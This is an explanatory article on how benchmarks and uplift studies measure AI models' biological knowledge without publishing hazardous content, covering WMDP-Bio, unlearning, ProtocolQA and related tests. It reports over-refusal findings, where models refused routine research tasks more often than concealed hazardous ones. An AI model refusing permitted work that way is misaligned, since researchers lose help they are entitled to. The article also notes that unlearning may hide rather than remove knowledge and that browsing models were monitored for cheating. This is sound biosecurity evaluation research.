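# How benchmarks assess AI models' biological knowledge without testing hazardous content

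## What these tests measure, and why they avoid dangerous content

Biological capability tests use questions, tasks and experiments to measure how much a language model knows about biology and how well it can help with laboratory work. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to written requests. Developers run these tests before they release a model, government institutes run them as an outside check, and research groups publish some of them for anyone to use. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare different models on the same tasks.

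These tests exist because a model that can teach a student virology might also help someone start an outbreak. Measuring that help directly would require writing questions about how to cause harm, along with the correct answers. Test designers therefore measure related but less dangerous knowledge, and most disputes about the results concern how well this knowledge indicates the help a model could give.

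### Dual-use knowledge and information hazards

Biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that no "bright lines" divide information that could only do harm from information that is safe to share. A discovery that looks harmless may help an attacker, and an alarming one may lead someone to develop a treatment. Scientists often overlook the dual-use potential of their own work, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

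In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the underlying problem an "information hazard", a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. Specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, can create this risk, as can a general idea without the details. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also create it, because an attacker would otherwise have to search through a vast number of facts to find the few that matter.

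A benchmark of dangerous answers would be hazardous in all these ways. It would give attackers data in its answer key and ideas in its questions. The selection may be the worst part, because experts would have picked out of an enormous literature what an attacker most needs to know. Such a list would do damage even if every item on it had already been published.

Secrecy can also do harm by limiting research and hiding mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because, they said, no existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Similarly, outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a secret benchmark. As a compromise, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025)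 suggest in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party, and print that party's statement.

### Four ways to keep dangerous content out

A proxy is something harmless or less sensitive that researchers measure in place of the dangerous ability. Proxies and secrecy between them give designers four options:

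- They can ask about nearby knowledge, as the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP-Bio does with questions close to dangerous facts.
- They can test routine techniques, as in the 100 everyday laboratory tasks of BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* in November 2026.
- They can use harmless organisms or DNA, so that people or models work through a real procedure on a safe substitute, such as the harmless viral vector in the Active Site laboratory trial.
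- They can withhold the test set, keeping it among developers, evaluators and governments, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends for private datasets.

Developers combine these approaches. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing code, sorts biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities, and private tests of high-risk abilities. Even the high-risk tests rely heavily on proxies. For one of them, experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones, wrote 60 full protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for handling them, and drew 400 multiple-choice questions from the protocols. Four models scored between 44% and 51%.

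Meta used scores like these to compare its model with three others that anyone could already download, and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. A proxy works for this comparison if it reflects hazardous knowledge about equally well for every model, because the ranking then holds even though nobody knows what score would indicate danger. Claiming that a model is safe in absolute terms would require knowing that score.

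*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) states as a design principle that a benchmark should test abilities that could help someone cause serious harm "while minimizing information hazards". These aims conflict because a proxy less similar to the dangerous ability is safer to publish but reveals less about that ability.

### Four kinds of evaluation

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests of a model's knowledge, applied capability and refusal from uplift studies, which examine people using a model.

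Knowledge questions are the cheapest type of test. They show whether a model can produce or recognise a fact, but not whether it would apply the fact sensibly to a messy problem or whether a reader could act on the answer. Scores also depend heavily on format. In another of Meta's private proxy tests, the company's model got 69.5% of the single-answer questions right and 28.7% of the multiple-response questions, which have several correct answers. The two sets contain different questions, so format may not explain the whole gap, but a score of "70% on biology" means little unless the question format is also reported.

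Applied laboratory tasks come closer to real work. A model might have to find the fault in a protocol, interpret raw results, or write code for a laboratory robot. Some of these tasks test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A written test can capture the part that an experienced biologist can put into words, such as why an experiment probably failed, but it cannot measure steady hands or sterile technique. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks leave out the user, and a beginner may not know how to ask for the expert knowledge a model has.

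Applied tests can also underestimate what AI systems can do. Agents are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent combined with specialist biological software may have abilities that do not appear when evaluators test each alone.

Researchers disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge offers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. A second SecureBio article, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), reports on conversations from the Active Site trial in which models often gave novices wrong advice. Forecasts depend on what held the novices back. Better models will probably make a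 large difference if it was bad advice, but may not if it was a lack of hand skills.

Refusal tests measure whether a model answers, and a model that declines may still know the answer. They also have to count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) pairs 61 routine research tasks with 46 that conceal a hazard. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of good judgement. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", and the systems may have been reacting to those words more than to danger.

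Refusals also distort the other scores, because a model can score low on a knowledge test by declining to answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* therefore separates tests of a model's maximum ability from tests of its safeguards. Developers generally run the maximum-ability tests before adding safeguards.

Uplift studies give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' results. The task may be on a computer, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), or at a laboratory bench. Only these studies measure what people actually achieve, but Marshall and colleagues note that they are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. Slowness is a particular problem when models change within months. The Active Site trial, for example, ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared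 the following February.

None of the four is a measure of biological risk, a point that NTI (2026), a security non-profit, makes in describing its working group on evaluation practice. Risk also depends on who uses the model, what they intend, which materials they can get and what safeguards are in place.

### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in December 2024. The taxonomy classifies each evaluation by both method and domain.

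There are three methods: benchmarks; red-team exercises, in which people (usually experts) play the part of an attacker and adapt as they go; and controlled studies with human participants. The four domains are scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and automated processes. That last domain concerns whether a model can carry out steps by itself, as opposed to knowing how someone would. Any test that the developer runs with protections switched on may also count as a safeguard evaluation. The four kinds of evaluation fit roughly like this:

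| Kind of evaluation | Method in the taxonomy | Domain in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Benchmark | Scientific knowledge or hazardous biological knowledge |
| Applied laboratory tasks | Benchmark | Scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge or automated processes |
| Refusal tests | Benchmark or red-team exercise | Safeguard evaluation |
| Uplift studies | Controlled study | Any of the four domains |

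The domains differ in how openly they can be tested. A benchmark can test scientific reasoning directly, because none of the content needs to be hidden. Only hazardous knowledge requires proxies or secrecy. The taxonomy also classes troubleshooting knowledge as hazardous when it bears on a step towards a biological threat, so the same skill can count as scientific or hazardous depending on the task.

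The Frontier Model Forum also appended what it calls an incomplete list of 18 public documents on such evaluations from 2023 and 2024. Twelve involve benchmarks and six involve controlled studies, so most of this early public evidence was about models rather than people.

### Uplift and the risk ratio

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. A novice who completes a task with a model's help might have managed with a textbook, so researchers need a control group to find out how often people succeed without the model. They assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups differ, as far as possible, only in access to the model.

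A common summary of the result is the risk ratio, the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in the other:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{successes with the model} \,/\, \text{people with the model}}{\text{successes without it} \,/\, \text{people without it}}$$

The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness. Here "risk" means the chance of success. Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with a model and 8 of 40 succeed without one. The rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean the group with the model did worse.

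The ratio hides the size of the change. All three of these invented results give 1.5:

| With a model | Without a model | Risk ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 12 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 3 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 1.5 | 1 |

Success is 50% more likely in every row. One extra success in a thousand is negligible for a classroom exercise, but it might matter if the task is a step towards an epidemic.

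Small counts also make the ratio unstable. In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with access to AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to about 1.18.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a small trial comparing novices who used the model Beam with novices who used another model, Kimi K3. On a written planning task, the Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. Citing the small sample and a large outlier, Beam's developer concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. Even that conclusion seems too strong, because a trial too small to establish a difference usually can't rule one out either.

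The difficulty of the task also limits what a study can find. No group can do better than 100%, so the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the control group's success rate. If 80% of people succeed without a model, the largest possible ratio is 1.25. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine, safe procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with a model finished, compared with one of the five without, which is a ratio of 3 but a difference of only two people. The researchers still judged that the control group found the task too easy for it to be a good test, though they acknowledged that staff had helped participants who got stuck.

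### Routine help and operational uplift

If a large, well-run trial found that a model helps novices grow cells or copy DNA, it would show uplift on a routine technique that biology students learn. Operational uplift is narrower, covering only the steps that someone attempting an attack would have to carry out. Uplift on a routine technique counts towards it only if the attack requires that technique, the attacker could not already do it or easily learn it, and the attacker could also complete the remaining steps.

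A hypothetical project shows how much the overall chance of success depends on the remaining steps. It has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises one step to 75%, the overall chance rises to about 5%. If it raises every step to 75%, the overall chance rises to about 24%. But if one step is impossible for the person, improving the other four leaves the overall chance at zero. A study of a single technique can't show which of these situations applies.

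Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that a piece of information is less hazardous when many of the other pieces needed are also missing, and that the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. They suggest that this piece may be tacit knowledge of a technique, in which case help with a seemingly mundane task could add a lot of risk.

This is why the two sorts of uplift are so hard to separate. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, observe that weapons development and ordinary biology often need the same materials and technology. Refusing to help with any shared technique would also cut off medical research. Marshall and colleagues describe the edge of the high-risk area as a gradient, and use the term "close-to-boundary" for knowledge that touches on dangerous subjects but should stay available.

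A partial remedy is to say in advance whose success would be worrying. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift is poorly defined until researchers specify a threat model, meaning a description of the imagined attacker's motives and resources. Depending on the attacker, the right measure may be whether a procedure works at all within a set time or how much of a harmless substitute it yields. Chan and colleagues propose going further by separately measuring how well users at different levels of expertise find information, plan, troubleshoot, do physical work and recover from failure. This would show which stages a model helps with and which users it helps most. It would not distinguish good purposes from bad ones, because a vaccine researcher goes through the same stages as an attacker.

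## WMDP-Bio: multiple-choice questions close to dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, was the first large public test of knowledge close to weapons development. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The 1,273 questions on biology make up WMDP-Bio, and the rest cover cybersecurity and chemistry. Every question has four options and one right answer, so software can mark the answers. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000.

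Most earlier tests by governments and developers were private, so outside researchers could not use them to look for remedies. Each test also covered only a few routes to harm, so a model could fail them all and still be useful for an untested route. Li and colleagues designed WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to check whether "unlearning" techniques had removed it from a model. The second purpose explains some design choices that would look odd in a test meant only for measurement.

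### Three levels of hazard

The design sorts biological knowledge into three levels. General biology, the kind found in school textbooks, is harmless, and a model should keep it. Dangerous knowledge would directly help someone build a weapon, so a public test can't include it. Between the two lies expert knowledge that is close to dangerous, and every WMDP question comes from there. (BioTIER, a later benchmark, applies risk tiers to users' requests.)

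Li and colleagues looked for questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. If the dangerous knowledge were how to open a particular bank vault, a precursor would be how combination locks work in general, because a thief would need to learn that first. A neighbour would be how to open a cheaper safe from the same manufacturer, and a component would be how to use one of the necessary tools. Someone who knows all this is more likely to open the vault than someone who knows none of it, but may still fail.

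Some of these relationships provide better evidence than others. If a model lacks precursor knowledge, it probably also lacks the knowledge that depends on it. A neighbouring topic is informative only if models that learn one topic usually learn the other, which is plausible when the same papers discuss both. That a model knows one component is only weak evidence that it knows the rest.

WMDP-Bio is based on a threat model that follows an attacker from the first plan to the final release, and its questions are ones that might come up along the way. Coverage of the release stage is thin, with only questions about history, because more detail was considered too sensitive.

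Some critics object that a lack of materials and equipment hinders attackers more than a lack of knowledge does. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce those physical obstacles, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain.

Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as how to handle pathogens safely. A developer who uses WMDP to guide unlearning will tend to remove whatever the test covers, and a model without that knowledge would be less useful to people who work with pathogens. (LabSafety Bench later tested safety knowledge separately.) Li and colleagues thought offensive and defensive knowledge were easier to separate in biology than in cybersecurity, where most knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. They thought some categories of biological knowledge mainly help attackers, so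 a developer could remove them with little harm to medicine.

### Filtering the questions

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team then screened the questions for hazards in three steps. First, subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped those questions immediately. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two further experts reviewed every question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the release against US export controls, which limit the sharing of some weapons-related technical information.

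The team removed 122 biology questions as sensitive, about 9% of the removed and published questions combined. That share is substantial given that the writers were already trying to stay below the dangerous level, and it suggests that experts can't reliably tell whether a question is too dangerous while they are writing it.

Reviewing questions one at a time can also miss the risk that a selection of individually harmless facts can guide an attacker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". They rely on the screening to reduce that risk, but the steps they describe cover individual questions, not the collection as a whole.

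### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing should still get about 25% on a four-choice test. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score $s$ is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Li and colleagues tested several models before and after applying their unlearning method. The corrected figures here apply the formula to their scores:

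| Model | Score | Corrected | Score after unlearning | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 52% | 31.2% | 8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 66% | 34.0% | 12% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 67% | 30.7% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 76% | Not tested | Not tested |

The correction makes the effect look larger. Zephyr-7B's raw score roughly halved, but its estimated knowledge fell by about five sixths, from 52% to 8%.

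The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. Test-takers often know enough to rule out an option or two, and the formula counts part of that advantage as full knowledge. It also assumes that a model with no knowledge would score 25%, which turned out to be wrong for WMDP-Bio.

### Using unlearning to test the proxy

WMDP is a useful proxy only if scores on its questions track knowledge of more dangerous material. Li and colleagues checked this with the 122 biology questions they had removed and kept as a private held-out set. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on both this set and WMDP's own questions, before and after suppressing the model's hazardous knowledge.

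Their unlearning method, called RMU, continues a model's training with two competing aims. When the model reads papers on hazardous biology, the training pushes its activations, the numbers it computes internally, towards a fixed random pattern. When it reads ordinary Wikipedia text, the training penalises any departure from the original activations. The training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

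where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the distance from the random pattern, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the change on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second counts. The training uses the papers from which the writers drew their questions, but never the questions themselves.

Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

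The check provides limited evidence because it used only one small model. With 122 questions, a score near 64% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way, so "about the same" could still mean a moderate difference. The check also doesn't show how larger models compare on the two sets, and those are the models developers have to make decisions about.

The fall after unlearning is weaker evidence than it looks that WMDP is a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because the method also removed basic virology. On MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, Zephyr-7B's virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, while its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. A model that has lost introductory virology will probably fail hazardous virology questions too, however closely WMDP tracks dangerous knowledge. The same reasoning would make MMLU's virology exam a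 proxy for dangerous knowledge, since scores on it also fell after unlearning.

The scores before unlearning are more informative. They suggest that the removed questions were no harder for this model than the published ones, so whatever worried experts about the removed questions apparently did not make them more difficult. A convincing test would give both sets to many models of different strengths and check whether the two sets rank the models similarly, though this would still only compare one multiple-choice test with another.

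### What low and high scores mean

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They do not take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Similarly, passing a driving theory test does not prove that someone can drive.

High scores may also reflect memorisation rather than understanding, because many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Li and colleagues suggest following a high score with closer testing, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts.

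Low scores on WMDP-Bio are less reassuring when a model can look things up. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text with hazardous biology filtered out. The filtered models scored well below an otherwise identical unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio, with no apparent loss of general ability. The researchers then used another language model to write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on these questions when they were given the relevant abstract with each one.

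A low WMDP-Bio score is evidence about what a model can recall, but an agent with a search tool may not need to recall much. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same tool directly, which would limit how much the model adds. How much it adds depends on whether the person could find and understand the right paper without the model's help, and WMDP-Bio can't measure this because it involves no users.

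A low score is also weaker evidence of ignorance when a model has been through unlearning than when it never learned the material. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They acknowledge that RMU, their unlearning method, may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

### Finding the answer without the question

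O'Brien and colleagues found that someone could get 46% of WMDP-Bio right without any knowledge of biology by always choosing the longest option. The question writers probably made correct answers longer by accident, since a true statement often needs qualifications that an invented wrong answer does not.

The researchers then showed three language models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice what random guessing would give. Contamination is unlikely to explain the highest score, which came from Llama 3.3 70B, because that model's reported training data ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

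All three models chose the right option on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. Three models guessing blindly would all be right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as open to shortcuts and removed them, leaving a "robust" subset of 868. Their own models' scores show how much this matters:

| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
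| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Weaker filter | 41% | 57% | 34% |
| Stronger filter | 40% | 49% | 35% |

After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model's apparent knowledge falls by about a third, from 37% on the full test to 24% on the robust subset.

Some of that knowledge was probably real, though. A model with biological knowledge can sometimes rule out three of the four options as false without the question. The unfiltered model scored 17 to 24 points higher than the filtered ones on the shortcut questions, whereas a shortcut based only on format should have helped all of them about equally. The robust subset is also imperfect, because it keeps any question that only one or two of the three models could answer from the options alone.

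Another version of the test makes it harder to compare options by presenting each answer separately and measuring the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that make sense only when all the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above", and kept 1,076. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, which suggests that much of their remaining advantage on the robust subset came from comparing options rather than knowing biology.

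The shortcuts also undermine the correction for guessing. If a model answers what it knows and otherwise chooses the longest option, the right baseline is closer to 46% than 25%. Zephyr-7B's 63.7% would then correspond to knowing about 33% of the answers instead of 52%. Nobody has shown that Zephyr-7B used this rule, but the estimate depends heavily on how a model chooses when it doesn't know the answer.

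The filtered models never read most of the hazardous material, yet they scored about 40% on the full test. Zephyr-7B, a model of similar size, scored 31.2% after unlearning with RMU. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but RMU may have damaged Zephyr-7B's ability to process any questions on these subjects. If so, its score is a poor guide to how a model that simply lacked the knowledge would perform.

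### Saturation

By 2026 the leading models scored about 90%. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports 87% or 88% for Grok 4, depending on the version. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four leading models, all within two points of one another. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published by xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI, reports a slightly lower score for Grok 4.6 than for its predecessor.

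| Model | WMDP-Bio score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% |
| Muse Spark | 88.4% |

Ranking these models by their WMDP-Bio scores would be meaningless. The gap between Meta's highest and lowest scores is about 24 questions out of 1,273. A 90% score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way from chance alone, and differences in method add to the uncertainty. Meta discards refused questions before calculating a score, while SpaceXAI runs the test without its usual safeguards.

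Comparison with human experts stopped being useful even earlier. Meta cites one expert baseline of about 60%, measured on a subset of the questions, but GPT-4 had already scored 82.2% in the original paper. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes two of the three benchmarks it examined, including WMDP, as "largely saturated". Some of the rise in scores since 2024 may come from contamination, because the questions and answers have been public throughout.

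A saturated average can also hide progress on the hardest questions, because it gives every question the same weight. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. They found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks.

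WMDP-Bio can also miss progress when scores are below the ceiling. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 82% on WMDP-Bio, the same as the older Nova 1.0 Pro. But on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the newer model scored 29% and the older one 15%.

Amazon also commissioned an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, which placed Nova 2.0 Lite below the company's risk threshold for biology. This fits the original warning that a high score alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The study found a meaningful improvement in another field, radiological weapons, so it could detect some kinds of help. But Krishna and colleagues give no figures for biology, and they credit the company's safety systems for the result, so refusals may have limited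 the participants as much as gaps in the model's knowledge did.

Developers have reached different conclusions about models with nearly identical WMDP-Bio scores. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 90.0%, and the company judged that the model was below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge and would give limited practical help to someone already trained. Meta's Muse Spark Contemplating scored 90.3%, and Meta could not rule out that the model was "high risk" without safeguards, so it released the model with protections that it judged sufficient. Both companies ran other tests and use their own definitions of risk, which must account for the disagreement.

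## LAB-Bench and its successors: finding faults in ordinary protocols

Experiments often fail because of small mistakes, such as skipping a wash or adding too little of an ingredient, and the cause may not be obvious when the failure appears hours later. Troubleshooting means working out what went wrong and what to change. A test can measure this skill without dangerous content because everyday procedures, such as copying DNA, go wrong in many of the same ways as more sensitive work. The test designer plants an error in an ordinary, working protocol and checks whether a model can find it. Unlike WMDP-Bio's questions, this requires a model to apply its knowledge to a particular procedure.

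### ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench

LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) appeared in 2024 with more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical research work such as searching the literature, reading figures, using databases and handling DNA sequences. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the paper on its successor, describes LAB-Bench as the first benchmark of practical, real-world research tasks in biology.

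ProtocolQA is the troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench. Each question gives a protocol with an error, describes a disappointing result, and offers several possible fixes. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes an example with five options, one of which is that there is not enough information to answer. Random guessing on that question would succeed 20% of the time.

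BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, asks models to find mistakes in lab protocols without giving them answers to choose from. Its 800 test cases come from protocols for 11 techniques, including DNA sequencing and PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. Each test case contains one mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes that stop a model from scoring well by objecting to anything unusual. A second language model marks the answer by comparing it with the original and altered passages.

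### A worked example

Many reactions need a buffer, a solution that keeps conditions such as acidity steady. Suppliers often sell it in concentrated form, and a "10x" buffer is ten times as strong as the reaction needs. For a reaction with a total volume of 50 microlitres, the right amount is

$$\frac{50}{10} = 5 \text{ microlitres}$$

Suppose the altered protocol says 0.5 microlitres. If water still brings the total to 50, the strength of the buffer in the reaction is

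$$\frac{10 \times 0.5}{50} = 0.1$$

which is a tenth of what it should be. The reaction will probably produce little or nothing.

The figure of 0.5 microlitres doesn't look wrong by itself, because protocols often call for such small volumes of other ingredients. A model has to connect the "10x" label, the total volume and the buffer volume, which may be in different parts of the protocol. If the protocol lists a fixed amount of water, there is a second clue, because ingredients that should add up to 50 microlitres add up to 45.5. A harmless change might be to add the water before the buffer instead of after it, and a model that blamed this change for the failure would be wrong.

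A multiple-choice version might say that the reaction produced almost no DNA and offer these fixes:

- Use 5 microlitres of buffer.
- Use 50 microlitres of buffer.
- Store the finished product somewhere colder.
- Use a larger tube.
- There is not enough information to answer.

The first option is the correct answer. But two of the options mention the buffer, so a model that can interpret "10x" could compare those two without searching the protocol for the fault.

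In a free-text version, the model gets only the protocol and the failed result, and has to write the fix itself. "Use 5 microlitres of the 10x buffer" is clearly right, and "check your ingredients" is too vague. "Add more buffer" is harder to mark because it identifies the fault but doesn't give the correct amount. A long list of possible causes could include the right one by luck, so the prompts in LABBench2 ask for a single important error.

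### Why the scores disagree

Shanghai AI Lab ran ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench on the same models in 2025. These were the five highest scorers on ProtocolQA, alongside the expert baselines from the original papers:

| | ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | BioLP-bench (free text) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 79.0% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 20.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.2% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 37.0% |
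| o4-mini | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.9% | 44.6% |

The two tests rank these models in almost exactly opposite orders. Chance may explain some of the differences on ProtocolQA, which has only about 100 questions, but BioLP-bench is large enough that the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini must be real. Much weaker models score poorly on both tests. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, scored 19.4% on ProtocolQA, about what guessing would give, and 8.9% on BioLP-bench.

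Ivanov had noticed a similar mismatch in older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had close scores on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%) but scored 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench. He concluded that the tests may not measure what their designers think, and that nobody knows why the results differ. One possible reason is that ProtocolQA gives a symptom and a short list of fixes, while BioLP-bench requires the model to search the whole protocol.

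OpenAI's results suggest that the answer format matters a great deal. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions as free text and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus scored 54%. Experts had scored 79% on the multiple-choice version, or about 74% after a correction for guessing among five options. Different people took the two versions, but the options probably helped the multiple-choice group a lot.

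Even o3, the strongest model in OpenAI's comparison, fell short of the 42% median. In the same year, Shanghai AI Lab reported that models had overtaken experts on BioLP-bench. The BioLP-bench baseline is easier to beat, though, because it comes from people with at least a bachelor's degree and hands-on experience, while OpenAI used only scientists with PhDs. Meta also later reported much lower scores on BioLP-bench, between 12.5% and 25.0% for the four models it compared, all free to download.

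### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or search results. It is a particular problem for planted-error tests because the original protocols are often public, even if the questions are not. A model that has memorized the published buffer protocol could identify the change from 5 to 0.5 by comparing the two versions rather than by troubleshooting, even if it could not interpret "10x".

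One remedy is to block websites during the test. When OpenAI let models browse the web, it removed sites on a block list from their search results. It also used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to look for cheating in the browsing records, and staff reviewed every case it flagged. Blocking sites can stop a model from looking up the answer, but it doesn't help if the protocol was in the model's training data.

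The other remedy is to use protocols that have never been online. Outside reviewers of OpenAI's testing recommended an uncontaminated alternative to ProtocolQA, and the company built TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols that they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They wrote three questions for each protocol, 156 in all, by introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failure it would cause. Other experts reviewed the questions.

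Many of the mistakes involve tacit knowledge, such as the right way to break up a sample. Another 12 experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a warning threshold for models. Every model scored below it, and o3 again scored highest. With only 12 experts, the threshold depends heavily on the scores of two or three people.

New protocols reduce contamination but may not eliminate it. Laboratories around the world use similar versions of the standard methods, so a model's training data may include a protocol that closely resembles an unpublished one. The questions also have to stay private to remain useful. OpenAI still used both the free-text ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench when it tested *GPT-5.5 Instant* in 2026.

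### Longer protocols and natural mistakes

LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, including 125 in ProtocolQA2, a new version of the troubleshooting test. The designers hired experts who had PhDs or were working towards them. These experts took public protocols or their own, some of them unpublished, and introduced errors that would clearly ruin the result. The protocols are longer and more complicated than those in the original test, the answers are free text, and in some questions the model has to find the error in a document such as a PDF.

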